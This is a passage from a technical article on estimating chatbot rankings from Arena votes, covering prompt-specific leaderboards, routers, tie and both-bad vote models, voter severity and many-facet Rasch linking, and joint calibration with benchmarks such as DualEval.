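The researchers tested the predictions on 41,507 held-out comparisons among 34 chatbots, using log loss, which is lower when a method gives higher probabilities to the votes people cast. The marginal leaderboard beat a baseline that gives every outcome the same probability. The best version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard beat the marginal leaderboard by several times as much, and the method's predictions improved with more votes and larger networks.

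The text of a prompt therefore contains much information about the vote. But this test alone doesn't show that the chatbots' ranking changes from prompt to prompt. A network could also reduce its loss by learning that votes are close on some prompts and lopsided on others, even if the same chatbot is ahead on all of them.

A router is a better test of whether the order of chatbots changes from prompt to prompt. It sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted coefficient for that prompt. If one chatbot were best on every prompt, a router could at most match its score. In January 2025 Frick and colleagues entered routers of four sizes on Arena as if they were ordinary chatbots and collected 8,616 votes. The best of the 34 chatbots available to the routers, an experimental version of Google's Gemini, scored 1364. All four routers scored higher, and the top one reached 1389, first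 place on the site at the time.

A lead of 25 points corresponds to winning about 54% of votes, so the gain was modest. The top router was one of the smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to chance. The routers' advantage was larger where single chatbots were weak. When the researchers compared each system's score in its worst category, the best router led the best single chatbot by 51 points. The largest router sent many math prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini.

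The researchers also ran the routers on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers. The largest router scored 59.3, against 59.2 for the best single model, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five smaller routers scored between 54.9 and 58.4. Using the largest router, which was trained on votes, worked about as well as knowing the best model in advance and always using it, but switching between models brought no clear benefit.

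### Later routers

In February 2026, Arena released a routing product called Max, which draws on more than 5 million votes. According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, a version that competed under the name theta-hat ranked first overall, with 1500 points, and in every major category. Another version, which also takes speed into account, scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) justifies continuing with routers as models become better generalists on the grounds that the gaps in performance are more granular than overall leaderboards suggest.

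Max handled only text at first, but Arena later extended it to images, search and web development. Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that, for questions about images, Max sent 62% of prompts to one OpenAI model. Max beat the best single model by 3 points, or less than half a percentage point in expected votes. In the two image-editing arenas, it came second but answered faster than the leader.

Researchers can also use tests with known right answers to see how much strength varies with the prompt. They often compare routers with an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a chatbot that will answer correctly if there is one. The oracle would beat the best single chatbot even if the Rasch model were exactly right, so a gap between them is not by itself proof that chatbots have different specialties. On a prompt of difficulty 0, chatbots with strengths 1 and 0 succeed 73% and 50% of the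 time, and at least one of them succeeds 87% of the time. The oracle therefore scores 13 points higher than the stronger chatbot, by switching to the weaker one when only the weaker one would be right.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau*. The best ones trailed the oracle by 10 to 30 percentage points. Prompt-to-Leaderboard averaged 76.5% correct, slightly below the 77.0% of a simple method that looks up how the models did on similar past questions. On one benchmark, the researchers had the models answer each question ten times and used the majority result. About 93% of the gap to the oracle remained, so most of it didn't come from luck on a single attempt. Models differ in which questions they can answer, but the routers mostly failed to predict these differences from the question. They favored the models with the best overall records,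 even on hard questions where the few correct models were spread more evenly. Thirteen times as much training data, a larger network and more thorough training together added only 1.24 points on average.

Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) tested eight small models on four benchmarks and found that the best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap to the oracle. They caution that a router's failure doesn't prove that the prompt lacks the necessary information, since a better method might extract it. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that no model led in every domain, yet the best routers improved on the best single model by at most about 4%. Several routers did about as well as a rule that assigns each whole dataset to its strongest model, which suggests that they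 had mainly learned to distinguish broad kinds of task, such as math and code.

This supports a moderate version of the view. Model strengths differ between broad kinds of task, and a router can use those differences. They also differ between individual questions, but current methods can predict little of that variation from the question's text. Votes may be somewhat more predictable than correct answers, because they also reflect voters' tastes.

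### The constant that cancels

A prompt-specific leaderboard still doesn't reveal how hard the prompt is. Suppose the network outputs these coefficients for two prompts:

| Chatbot | Limerick | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | −3 |
| C | 0 | −4 |

The proof looks much harder, since every chatbot is 4 logits lower on it. But A leads B by one logit on both prompts, and B leads C by one logit, so the predicted votes are identical. More generally, adding any constant c(z) to every coefficient for prompt z gives

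[θ_i(z) + c(z)] − [θ_j(z) + c(z)] = θ_i(z) − θ_j(z)

The constant can differ for every prompt, and prompt difficulty is such a constant, with c(z) = −b_q. The level of a prompt's coefficients depends on the network's starting point and the details of training, so the levels of two prompts can't be compared. A variant of Prompt-to-Leaderboard that also learns from both-bad votes does give the level a reference point.

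The same problem affects simpler models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) gives each chatbot a baseline strength, which each feature of the prompt can raise or lower. To make the estimates unique, it requires the baselines to sum to zero across chatbots, and the effects of each feature to do so too. If math prompts made every chatbot worse by 3 logits, the estimated effect of math would be zero for every chatbot.

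For this reason, even a statement like "A is weak at proofs" needs a comparison with another model. If A's lead over B shrinks from 1 logit on limericks to 0.5 on proofs, A may be weaker at proofs or B may be stronger. Frick and colleagues therefore describe OpenAI's models by their predicted win rates against a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. By that measure, o1-mini was much stronger at arithmetic and much weaker at suspenseful horror stories.

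### Difficulty and sharpness

People often say that hard prompts separate models better. Arena makes a similar claim for Arena Expert, its ranking on expert-level prompts, which it calls "a great way to differentiate between frontier models". A claim of this kind concerns sharpness, not difficulty. Sharpness, a_q, multiplies the gap between two chatbots:

ln [ P(i beats j on q) / P(j beats i on q) ] = a_q (θ_i − θ_j)

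If the logit of a good answer from chatbot i to prompt q is a_q(θ_i − b_q), where θ_i is the chatbot's strength and b_q is the prompt's difficulty, then the difference between two chatbots' logits on the same prompt doesn't depend on b_q, as in the Rasch model, but it still depends on a_q. The table shows the effects of a_q and b_q for chatbots with strengths 1 and 0.

| Prompt | b_q | a_q | Stronger gives a good answer | Weaker gives a good answer | Stronger's share of split outcomes |
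|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, blunt | −2 | 0.5 | 82% | 73% | 62% |
| Easy, sharp | −2 | 2 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |
| Hard, blunt | 2 | 0.5 | 38% | 27% | 62% |
| Hard, sharp | 2 | 2 | 12% | 2% | 88% |

A hard prompt can be poor at separating strong chatbots from weak ones. If a question is so obscure that chatbots can only guess, the better one will have little advantage. A request for exactly 100 words can be easy and still separate careful models, which nearly always satisfy it, from careless ones. Hard prompts may well tend to separate models better, but this has to be tested with data. The test should use only decisive votes, since counting ties as half-wins would make the results depend on difficulty again.

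The votes can't determine the overall scale of the sharpness values a_q, because doubling every a_q and halving every strength leaves the predictions unchanged. An analyst therefore has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average sharpness to 1. Ratios of sharpness between prompts don't depend on this choice.

### Why one vote is not enough

A single vote between A and B can't give a useful estimate of a prompt's sharpness, a_q, even if the analyst already knows that A is one logit stronger. If A wins, a larger a_q always makes that vote more probable, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. If B wins, the estimate is zero, assuming that sharpness can't be negative. A prompt with a true sharpness of 1 would get an infinite estimate 73% of the time and an estimate of zero the other 27%.

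Even 100 votes between A and B on the same prompt would leave a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 1.44 around an estimate of 1. Chatbots closer in strength would need more votes still. Arena's visitors rarely repeat a prompt, so its data can't provide this. (In a crossed design, an analyst can estimate the sharpness of individual prompts.)

The solution is to assume that similar prompts have similar sharpness. The analyst can give all coding prompts one value, a_code, and estimate how much larger the gaps between chatbots are on coding prompts than on prompts in general. With 5,000 coding votes between chatbots one logit apart, the margin of error for a_code falls to about 0.06. The analyst can also let sharpness depend on the prompt's length or a numerical summary of its text instead of its category. Either way, the estimate describes the average prompt of its kind, so two prompts with the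 same category or features get the same value even if their sharpness is very different.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard pools prompts in this way too, but it is more flexible than a model with sharpness alone. Its coefficients can be broken down as

θ_i(z) = c(z) + a(z) θ_i + r_i(z)

where c(z) is the level that votes can't determine, a(z) is the sharpness of the prompt, and r_i(z) is whatever makes chatbot i better or worse on this prompt than its general strength would suggest. Sharpness stretches all the gaps by the same factor, so as long as it is positive, the order of the chatbots stays the same. Only the last term can change the order. If it is small, the chatbots still have one strength each, and the view that strength depends on the prompt is wrong in the way that matters most for a ranking.

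Arena's votes contain some clear reversals in rank. Avelar Menendez and colleagues fitted their model to ten chatbots from the 2025 release, using the ten category tags attached to its prompts. Grok-4 ranked first on a combination of tags typical of creative prompts and last on a combination typical of complex coding, and the 95% interval for each rank contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked second on the coding combination and ninth on the creative one. A positive sharpness can't change the order of the chatbots, so it couldn't produce either change.

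Many of the other differences were too uncertain to settle. On prompts tagged only as problem solving, for example, eight of the ten chatbots could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to eighth or lower. The method also assumes that the effects of tags add up, so Grok-4's last place on complex coding comes from summing six effects. Since each interval covers one chatbot at a time, a few will be wrong by chance in a table with a hundred entries. I would not expect these problems to account for the reversals for Grok-4 and Qwen-Max, because those reversals are so large.

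The width of an interval is also a poor guide to sharpness. The intervals were narrower for complex coding prompts than for creative ones, and Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest that the coding prompts had either more votes or clearer preferences. Only clearer preferences would mean that coding prompts are sharper. Similarly, in an older set of votes on five chatbots, they could not establish any order for prompts longer than about 1,127 tokens (word fragments). There was too little evidence about long prompts, so this result doesn't show that the chatbots are equally good at them.

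### Why averages mislead

An overall leaderboard has to combine prompts on which the gaps differ. Suppose A leads B by 0.2 logits on half of all prompts and by 2.0 logits on the other half. The average gap is 1.1 logits, but a marginal fit to votes between A and B gives a smaller number:

1. A gap of 0.2 logits gives A 55.0% of the votes, and a gap of 2.0 gives A 88.1%.
2. Over all prompts, A wins (55.0% + 88.1%) / 2 = 71.5%.
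3. The logit of 71.5% is ln(0.715 / 0.285), or about 0.92.

In Arena points, the marginal gap is 160 rather than 191, because the logistic curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens as it approaches 100%. Raising the gap from 0.2 to 1.1 adds 20 percentage points to A's share, but raising it from 1.1 to 2.0 adds only 13. Prompts with a large gap therefore contribute less to the average win rate than to the average gap.

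A deeper problem appears with a third chatbot, C. Suppose B leads C by as much as A leads B, which is 0.2 logits on the blunt prompts and 2 on the sharp ones. This would happen if A were one logit stronger than B, B were one logit stronger than C, and the prompts had a sharpness of 0.2 or 2. A would then lead C by 0.4 logits on the blunt prompts and 4 on the sharp ones.

| Pair | Blunt prompts | Sharp prompts | All prompts | Logit for all prompts |
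|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55.0% | 88.1% | 71.5% | 0.92 |
| B against C | 55.0% | 88.1% | 71.5% | 0.92 |
| A against C | 59.9% | 98.2% | 79.0% | 1.33 |

If the Bradley-Terry model held for all prompts together, A's lead over C would be 0.92 + 0.92 = 1.84 logits, and A would win 86% of their votes. It wins 79%, although the model holds exactly on each kind of prompt. A already wins nearly every sharp prompt against C, so extra strength can gain votes mainly on the blunt prompts, where it has little effect. An average of logistic curves with different slopes therefore isn't itself logistic, because it slows down more than a single logistic curve that rises equally fast at first.

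Fitting one score per chatbot to all three pairs, with equal numbers of votes, gives a gap of about 0.77 logits between A and B, compared with 0.92 without C. The comparison of A with B therefore depends on which other chatbots are on the site. Rasch's requirement of specific objectivity was meant to rule out this dependence.

With one vote per prompt, votes between A and B alone can't reveal the mixture, because they would look the same if every prompt had a gap of 0.92. The mismatch across three pairs suggests that something varies, but it doesn't show which prompts are sharp. In such mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, the analyst doesn't know which group a comparison belongs to, and Fang and colleagues describe them as notoriously difficult to analyze.

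Prompt-to-Leaderboard avoids part of this problem because it predicts win rates for each prompt. To rank chatbots for a company or a single user, Frick and colleagues average the predicted win rates over that user's prompts and then fit one Bradley-Terry model to the averages. In tests on Chinese-language and math prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from actual votes. The fitted scores are still an approximation, for the reason the three-chatbot example shows.

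Averaging the coefficients themselves would be simpler, but it can rank a chatbot first even if it loses most of the votes. Suppose A leads B by 5 logits on a fifth of prompts and trails by 1 logit on the rest. A's average coefficient is 0.2 logits higher than B's, yet A wins only 41% of the votes.

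## The view that ties and both-bad votes reveal difficulty

A prompt's coefficients lack a fixed level only when the analyst uses nothing but winners. Over a third of Arena's votes name no winner, and its public log from August 2024 codes a tie and a both-bad vote as different outcomes, as *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) describes. A both-bad vote is some evidence that the prompt was hard. On this view, arenas already collect the information they need to measure difficulty, but they discard it by counting every undecided vote as half a win for each side.

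### Two models of ties

Statisticians have two standard ways to give ties their own probability. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one in 1967, and Davidson published the other in 1970. Both are easier to write with φ_A = e^θ_A and φ_B = e^θ_B, which turn the Bradley-Terry formula into P(A wins) = φ_A / (φ_A + φ_B).

In the Rao-Kupper model, the voter can't notice a difference in quality smaller than some threshold, and calls a tie whenever the difference falls below it. The tie parameter λ is at least 1, and the threshold is ln λ:

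P(A wins) = φ_A / (φ_A + λφ_B)

P(B wins) = φ_B / (φ_B + λφ_A)

Ties get whatever probability is left. In the Davidson model, a tie behaves like a third competitor whose strength is tied to the average of the other two:

P(A wins) = φ_A / (φ_A + φ_B + ν√(φ_Aφ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(φ_Aφ_B) / (φ_A + φ_B + ν√(φ_Aφ_B))

If λ is 1.5 and ν is 0.5, both models predict that equally strong chatbots tie 20% of the time. For chatbots with strengths 1 and 0, they differ:

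| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's wins per win for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, λ = 1.5 | 64.4% | 15.9% | 19.7% | 3.27 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 59.8% | 18.1% | 22.0% | 2.72 |

In Davidson's model, decisive votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a strength gap of 1 between two chatbots gives the stronger one odds of e^1, or about 2.72 to 1. Under the Rao-Kupper model, an analyst who drops the ties and fits Bradley-Terry to the remaining votes will overstate the gap.

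*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) shows how a tie model changes the estimates. In Vienna, 303 students compared universities for a semester abroad. If each "no preference" counts as half a choice for each side, London has a 66% chance of beating Paris. A model with a threshold for ties gives 61% to London, 28% to Paris and 11% to no preference, much closer to the students' answers of 61%, 30% and 9%. Both methods rank the six universities in the same order.

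Arena's ties are harder to fit. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both models to 1.37 million Arena comparisons, of which 20.4% were ties, and found errors above 10% on the tie outcomes. One tie parameter for all pairs was too few. They let the parameter vary from pair to pair, building it from a contribution by each chatbot, and the errors on ties fell by two orders of magnitude. (Ties also account for most of the gain from the small correction for related chatbots in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*.)

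Difficulty cancels from every formula above, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model, so none of them measures it. Both models treat a tie as evidence that two chatbots are close in strength. Neither accounts for the possibility that both answers were perfect because the prompt was trivial, or that both were useless.

### An imaginary competitor fixed at zero

Frick and colleagues added that possibility in a variant of Prompt-to-Leaderboard that they call the grounded Rao-Kupper model. They imagine a third competitor in every battle, a "bad" answer whose coefficient is always zero. Let β_A and β_B be the two chatbots' coefficients on the prompt, and let φ now stand for e^β. The imaginary competitor has φ = e^0 = 1, which adds a 1 to each denominator:

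P(A wins) = φ_A / (φ_A + λφ_B + 1)

P(B wins) = φ_B / (φ_B + λφ_A + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + φ_A + φ_B)

The four outcomes must add up to 1, so a plain tie has the remaining probability:

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins) − P(both bad)

The tie formula printed in the paper appears to contain a slip. It leaves out B's wins and has φ_B in a place where φ_A belongs. For coefficients of 1 and 0 and a tie parameter of 1.5, it would give ties a probability of 1.1%, and the four outcomes would add up to only 91%. The remainder is 10.3%. Some algebra turns it into

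P(tie) = (λ − 1) φ_Aφ_B / (1 + φ_A + φ_B) × [1 / (φ_A + λφ_B + 1) + 1 / (φ_B + λφ_A + 1)]

This is never negative, and it is zero when λ is 1. The product φ_Aφ_B also makes plain ties rare when either coefficient is very low, so in this model a plain tie usually means both answers were good.

The table starts from coefficients of 1 and 0 with λ = 1.5, and then raises or lowers both coefficients by 2, as an easier or harder prompt would.

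| Prompt | β_A, β_B | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad | A's wins per win for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 3, 2 | 62.4% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 3.5% | 3.25 |
| Original | 1, 0 | 52.1% | 16.5% | 10.3% | 21.2% | 3.17 |
| Harder | −1, −2 | 23.4% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 66.5% | 2.92 |

Making the prompt harder by 2 logits raises the both-bad share from 21% to 67%, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model the same change would have no effect on any vote. The common level of the coefficients is therefore identifiable. With unlimited votes on one prompt, the both-bad share alone determines φ_A + φ_B, which equals the odds that a vote is not both-bad. The split of the decisive votes then separates φ_A from φ_B and determines λ.

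The drawback is that difficulty no longer cancels exactly from the decisive votes. A wins 3.17 times as often as B on the original prompt and 2.92 times as often on the harder one, a difference of 14 Arena points. The ratio always stays between 2.72, its limit on extremely hard prompts, and 3.27, its limit on extremely easy ones. The plain ties cause this distortion, because with λ = 1 the ratio would be φ_A/φ_B at every difficulty.

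Each coefficient in this model can be interpreted on its own. Frick and colleagues convert it into a percentage, φ/(1 + φ), and read it as roughly the chance that the chatbot's answer exceeds the voter's minimum standard. A and B reach 73% and 50% on the original prompt, and 27% and 12% on the harder one. These are the Rasch probabilities of success for chatbots of strengths 1 and 0 on prompts of difficulty 0 and 2.

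Two independent Rasch answers would both fail less often, 13% of the time on the original prompt instead of 21%. The grounded model corresponds to a voter who holds both answers to a single standard that varies from one vote to the next, so both answers are likely to miss the standard when it is high.

The network still has to learn each prompt's level from similar prompts. The routers that Frick and colleagues entered on Arena used the grounded version. Their success is weak evidence that the levels are right, because a router needs only the order of the chatbots on each prompt.

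### Do undecided votes follow the prompt?

The most direct evidence comes from *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, which tests whether a draw means that two chatbots are equally good. The paper uses three sets of votes from Arena: 106,000 battles between text chatbots, 24,000 between chatbots that search the web, and 30,000 between models that can read images. Draws made up 30% to 40% of each set.

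They first ran four rating systems through the battles in chronological order. These were Elo, two more elaborate systems from chess and video games (Glicko-2 and TrueSkill), and a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after each vote. Each system predicted the next outcome from its current ratings, then updated those ratings using the vote. The researchers then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws. Accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset, even though the systems still had to predict draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On the search battles, for instance, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

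The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 text battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Prompts rated 0 for difficulty were 1.37 times as likely as other prompts to end in a draw, and those rated 0 for subjectivity, the most objective ones, were 1.35 times as likely. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings had little effect. Draws were slightly rarer only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

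This supports part of the view. Draws depend on the prompt, and an estimator that pulls two ratings together after every draw is adding noise. But the finding about rating gaps is weaker than it looks, because the classical models also predict little change over the gaps common on a leaderboard. If equal chatbots draw 35% of the time, the Davidson model predicts 34% for chatbots 100 points apart and 32% for chatbots 200 points apart. (Rao-Kupper predicts a steeper fall, to 33% and 26%.)

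The evidence about difficulty has larger gaps:

- A language model supplied the difficulty ratings. It may find a prompt easy for reasons that have little to do with whether chatbots answer it well.
- Only the easiest prompts stood out. At every other difficulty level, including the hardest, the rate of draws didn't differ clearly from the rest.
- The study pooled plain ties with both-bad votes. On hard prompts, plain ties could have become rarer while both-bad votes became more common, and the total would have hidden both changes.

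The result is also hard to reconcile with the grounded model if λ is the same for every prompt. An easier prompt raises both chatbots' chances of winning outright, so the total share of undecided votes has to fall. In the table it falls from 69% on the harder prompt to 31% and then 18%. But the study found the most draws on the easiest prompts. To reproduce that, λ must be larger on those prompts. Frick and colleagues do allow the network to set a different λ for each prompt. That seems necessary, but it means that nearly all the information about difficulty comes from the both-bad votes.

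The share of both-bad votes varies with the kind of prompt. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counts these votes separately in 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Both-bad votes made up 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts, meaning single-turn ones without a tag for complexity, problem solving, code or math. They made up 17.2% on all English prompts, which implies about 19% on the rest. Under the grounded formula, the gap between easy prompts and the rest is roughly 0.3 logits, which is smaller than one might expect from a measure of difficulty. Language, length and all the difficulty tags together explained only about 2% of the variation in both-bad votes for a given pair of chatbots.

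### A hard prompt or a severe voter

The main objection is that the voter has usually written the prompt, so a both-bad vote may reflect either a difficult prompt or a strict voter.

Let s_v be the severity of voter v, the height of the standard that an answer has to reach. In the grounded model the standard is zero for everyone. If it can differ, each coefficient becomes θ_i − b_q − s_v, and the both-bad formula turns into

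logit of P(both bad) = b_q + s_v − ln(e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

Difficulty and severity enter the model only as a sum. For chatbots of strengths 1 and 0, a prompt of difficulty 2 from a voter of severity 0 has a 67% chance of a both-bad vote, and so does a prompt of difficulty 0 from a voter of severity 2. Each of the other three outcomes also has the same chance in both cases. More votes of this kind can't separate difficulty from severity, because an analyst could add any amount to a voter's severity, subtract it from the difficulty of all that voter's prompts, and predict the same data.

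Cattelan points out that two people can give identical preferences in paired comparisons even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all, so finding the zero point between liking and disliking takes further experiments or assumptions. The grounded model's assumption is that every voter's standard is at zero.

The assumption affects comparisons between topics. Frick and colleagues used the grounded model to chart how reliable OpenAI's models are on different topics, and remarked that some categories are harder for language models in general. Arithmetic may well be harder than horror fiction, but the chart would look the same if voters only judged arithmetic more strictly. Someone who asks for a calculation can often check it, and may reject an error that a reader of horror stories would forgive.

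Voters' standards also seem to vary a good deal. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* follows pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of both-bad votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In the grounded model, that rise is equivalent to every prompt becoming half a logit harder, which is more than the difference between easy English prompts and the rest.

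Because the prompts could have become harder too, the researchers controlled for language, content, difficulty tags and conversation length, which reduced the trend only to 1.57 points. Among voters with records spanning at least a month, comparing each voter with their own earlier votes gave a trend of 1.90 points. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, as one would expect if only voters' standards had risen.

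Rising standards are the best explanation of this pattern, though the study can't fully rule out the objection. Its log contains no text, so it can't hold the prompts fixed, and a voter who asked harder coding questions over time under the same tags would look like one who became a harsher judge. The trend was similar on prompts that the log flags as frequently repeated, at 1.61 points a month, but with a standard error of 0.96, the true trend could be zero.

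An arena could partly avoid the problem by comparing prompts from the same voter. Suppose one person sends a coding prompt and a poetry prompt to the same pair of chatbots and casts exactly one both-bad vote. In the formula above, the odds that this vote is on the coding prompt are e^(b_code − b_poem). The voter's severity cancels, just as difficulty cancels between two chatbots on one prompt. If many people send both kinds of prompt, the arena can estimate how much harder coding prompts are on average.

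Comparing prompts from the same voter requires that each person be equally severe about code and poetry, which the votes can't confirm. People who send both may also write easier code prompts than full-time programmers do. The method can't compare one voter's prompts with another's, because that requires different voters to judge the same thing.

### How examiners solve the problem

Boards that run speaking tests and clinical exams have the same difficulty with human raters. A candidate with a low mark may have been weak, or may have met a harsh examiner or a hard task. The many-facet Rasch model gives each of these its own term. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

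ln [ P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1) ] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is the level of what the rater judges, δ_i is the difficulty of the question on the rating form, α_j is the severity of the rater, and τ_k is the added difficulty of the step from rating k − 1 to rating k. When a voter marks a single answer as acceptable or not, the formula reduces to θ_i − b_q − s_v.

Adding a severity term to a model doesn't make severity identifiable, because the data also need links, just as a ranking needs a chain of battles connecting the chatbots. In a small example from *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013), persons A and B answer only questions 1 and 2, and persons C and D answer only questions 3 and 4. Each person gets one question right, but C and D may be much better and have had harder questions. On an arena, each voter and their own prompts form a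 separate group in the same way. Although all voters judge the same chatbots, this doesn't connect the groups, because the answers to a prompt are judged only by the voter who wrote it.

Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the Rasch software Facets, lists constraints that can separate task difficulty from candidate ability when every candidate did only one task. The analyst can declare all the tasks equally hard. If the candidates received their tasks at random, the analyst can instead assume that each task's candidates are equally able on average, so that differences in scores reflect the tasks. Linacre warns that such constraints, imposed after the fact, are partly arbitrary and will favor some candidates over others. Neither suits an arena very well. Assuming that all prompts are equally hard makes it impossible to measure their difficulty. Arena assigns chatbots to voters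 roughly at random, but voters choose their own prompts, as when programmers ask about code.

The better remedy is to make the ratings overlap, and a small overlap is enough. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000) studied a test of spoken English in which pairs of raters had few candidates in common. All the raters also scored six benchmark tapes. Even smaller sets of these tapes were enough to put every rater and candidate on one scale, though tapes of good speakers gave more stable links than tapes of poor ones.

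Linking raters in a chain can also work. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each judged four music clips, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. But when most candidates get only one rating, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) recommend in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* that all raters score the same linking set. This case is the closest match to an arena, where most prompts get only one vote.

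Links that arise by accident are less dependable. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyzes 142,030 marks from a British clinical exam for doctors and separates candidate ability, station difficulty and examiner severity. The full data were connected, but two consecutive sittings analyzed alone split into 19 disconnected subsets. Uto (2020) finds in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* that even when tests are linked, the accuracy of the common scale depends heavily on how many raters and tasks they share.

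### What an arena could copy

An arena could mix benchmark battles into its normal traffic. Each would show many voters the same stored prompt and two stored answers, with the usual four voting options. Differences in how often voters call both answers bad would then reflect how severe each voter is. The arena could subtract a voter's severity from the both-bad votes on that voter's own prompts, and the remainder would be difficulty.

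The best benchmarks would be ones that about half of voters reject, because a battle that everyone rejects can't distinguish severe voters from lenient ones. Even then, six benchmark votes would leave a standard error of about 0.8 logits on one voter's severity, and it would take about 100 to bring it down to 0.2. Few visitors would put up with that. (Raters of a speaking test give several scores per tape, so they need fewer tapes.)

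Estimating the average severity of a group is more realistic. If 1,000 people who ask about code each judged six benchmarks, the arena's operators could estimate the group's average severity to within about 0.1 logits. They could do the same for people who ask for poems, and then calculate how much of the difference in both-bad votes comes from the prompts.

Arena's votes already overlap somewhat on frequently repeated prompts, some of which it filters out before ranking. Those votes are an imperfect substitute for benchmarks because the answers differ from vote to vote and voters seldom reject both answers. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber*, 11.1% of the votes on repeated prompts were both-bad.

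The same study tested a correction for standards that rise over time. For each of 18 unchanged chatbots, the researchers estimated the monthly drift in both-bad votes from pairs that didn't include that chatbot, then subtracted that drift. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An arena that keeps a few old models in rotation can therefore compare both-bad rates from different months, but this corrects only for the average standard and doesn't identify which voters are severe within a month.

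The researchers also suggest asking voters in every battle which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable. At present, a voter who prefers one of two poor answers can either record that preference or reject both answers, so one of those judgments is lost. Marking each answer separately would give two Rasch-style results per battle as well as a preference.

All of these designs assume that a voter's severity is one number. But a programmer may be strict about code and easygoing about poems, and may judge answers to a stranger's stored prompt more leniently than answers they need themselves. Benchmarks of several kinds would reveal differences in severity between subjects. The difference between stored prompts and a voter's own questions is harder to fix, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what it was for.

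## The view that models and prompts should be calibrated together

Voter severity matters less if a computer can check the answer. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of who asked for it. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, consist of such tasks. They are also crossed designs, because every model can answer every question. But few people visit a chatbot to ask benchmark questions. Joint calibration tries to combine the strengths of both kinds of data. If the same models answer benchmark questions and arena prompts, the analyst can use the benchmark results to place the models on a scale, then try to place each arena prompt on the same scale.

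*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Berkeley, Arena and UCLA, is a detailed attempt at joint calibration. It estimates each model's strength together with each prompt's difficulty and sharpness. The preferences it fits are simulated by a reward model, a network trained on human votes to score answers, so no human votes enter the fit directly.

### How DualEval works

For a benchmark question, DualEval uses the standard two-parameter formula from psychometrics:

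p_iq = P(i answers q correctly) = σ(a_q(θ_i − b_q))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a logit into a probability. The estimated difficulty b_q of a question depends on which models failed it as well as how many. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives this as the reason for using such formulas, since a question that strong models fail is harder than one that the same number of weak models fail.

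An arena prompt usually has no answer key. DualEval still gives each model a probability of success on it, using the same formula, and predicts preferences from the difference:

P(i beats j on q) = σ(γ(p_iq − p_jq))

The fit estimates γ, starting from a default of 4. That default makes sense because the success curve for a prompt of sharpness 1 rises by about a quarter per logit at its steepest point. Multiplying a small gap in success probability near that point by 4 therefore gives roughly the gap that the Bradley-Terry model would use.

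The simulated preferences take several steps to produce:

1. Every model answers the prompt, and the reward model scores each answer.
2. The researchers rescale the scores in each domain to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. For each pair of answers, σ turns the difference in scores into a preference. A difference of one standard deviation becomes a 73% preference.
4. The 15% of pairs with the smallest differences count as ties, and the fit ignores them.
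5. The 15% of pairs whose better answer has the lowest score count as both-bad, unless they are already ties.

A both-bad pair counts as a failure for both models. It adds −ln(1 − p_iq) − ln(1 − p_jq) to the loss, at one-fifth the weight of a preference. A small penalty also pulls the strengths, difficulties and log sharpness values toward zero.

### Why difficulty no longer cancels

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of one logit gives the stronger model 73.1% of votes on every prompt. DualEval subtracts probabilities instead of logits, and the curve for probabilities flattens near 0 and 1.

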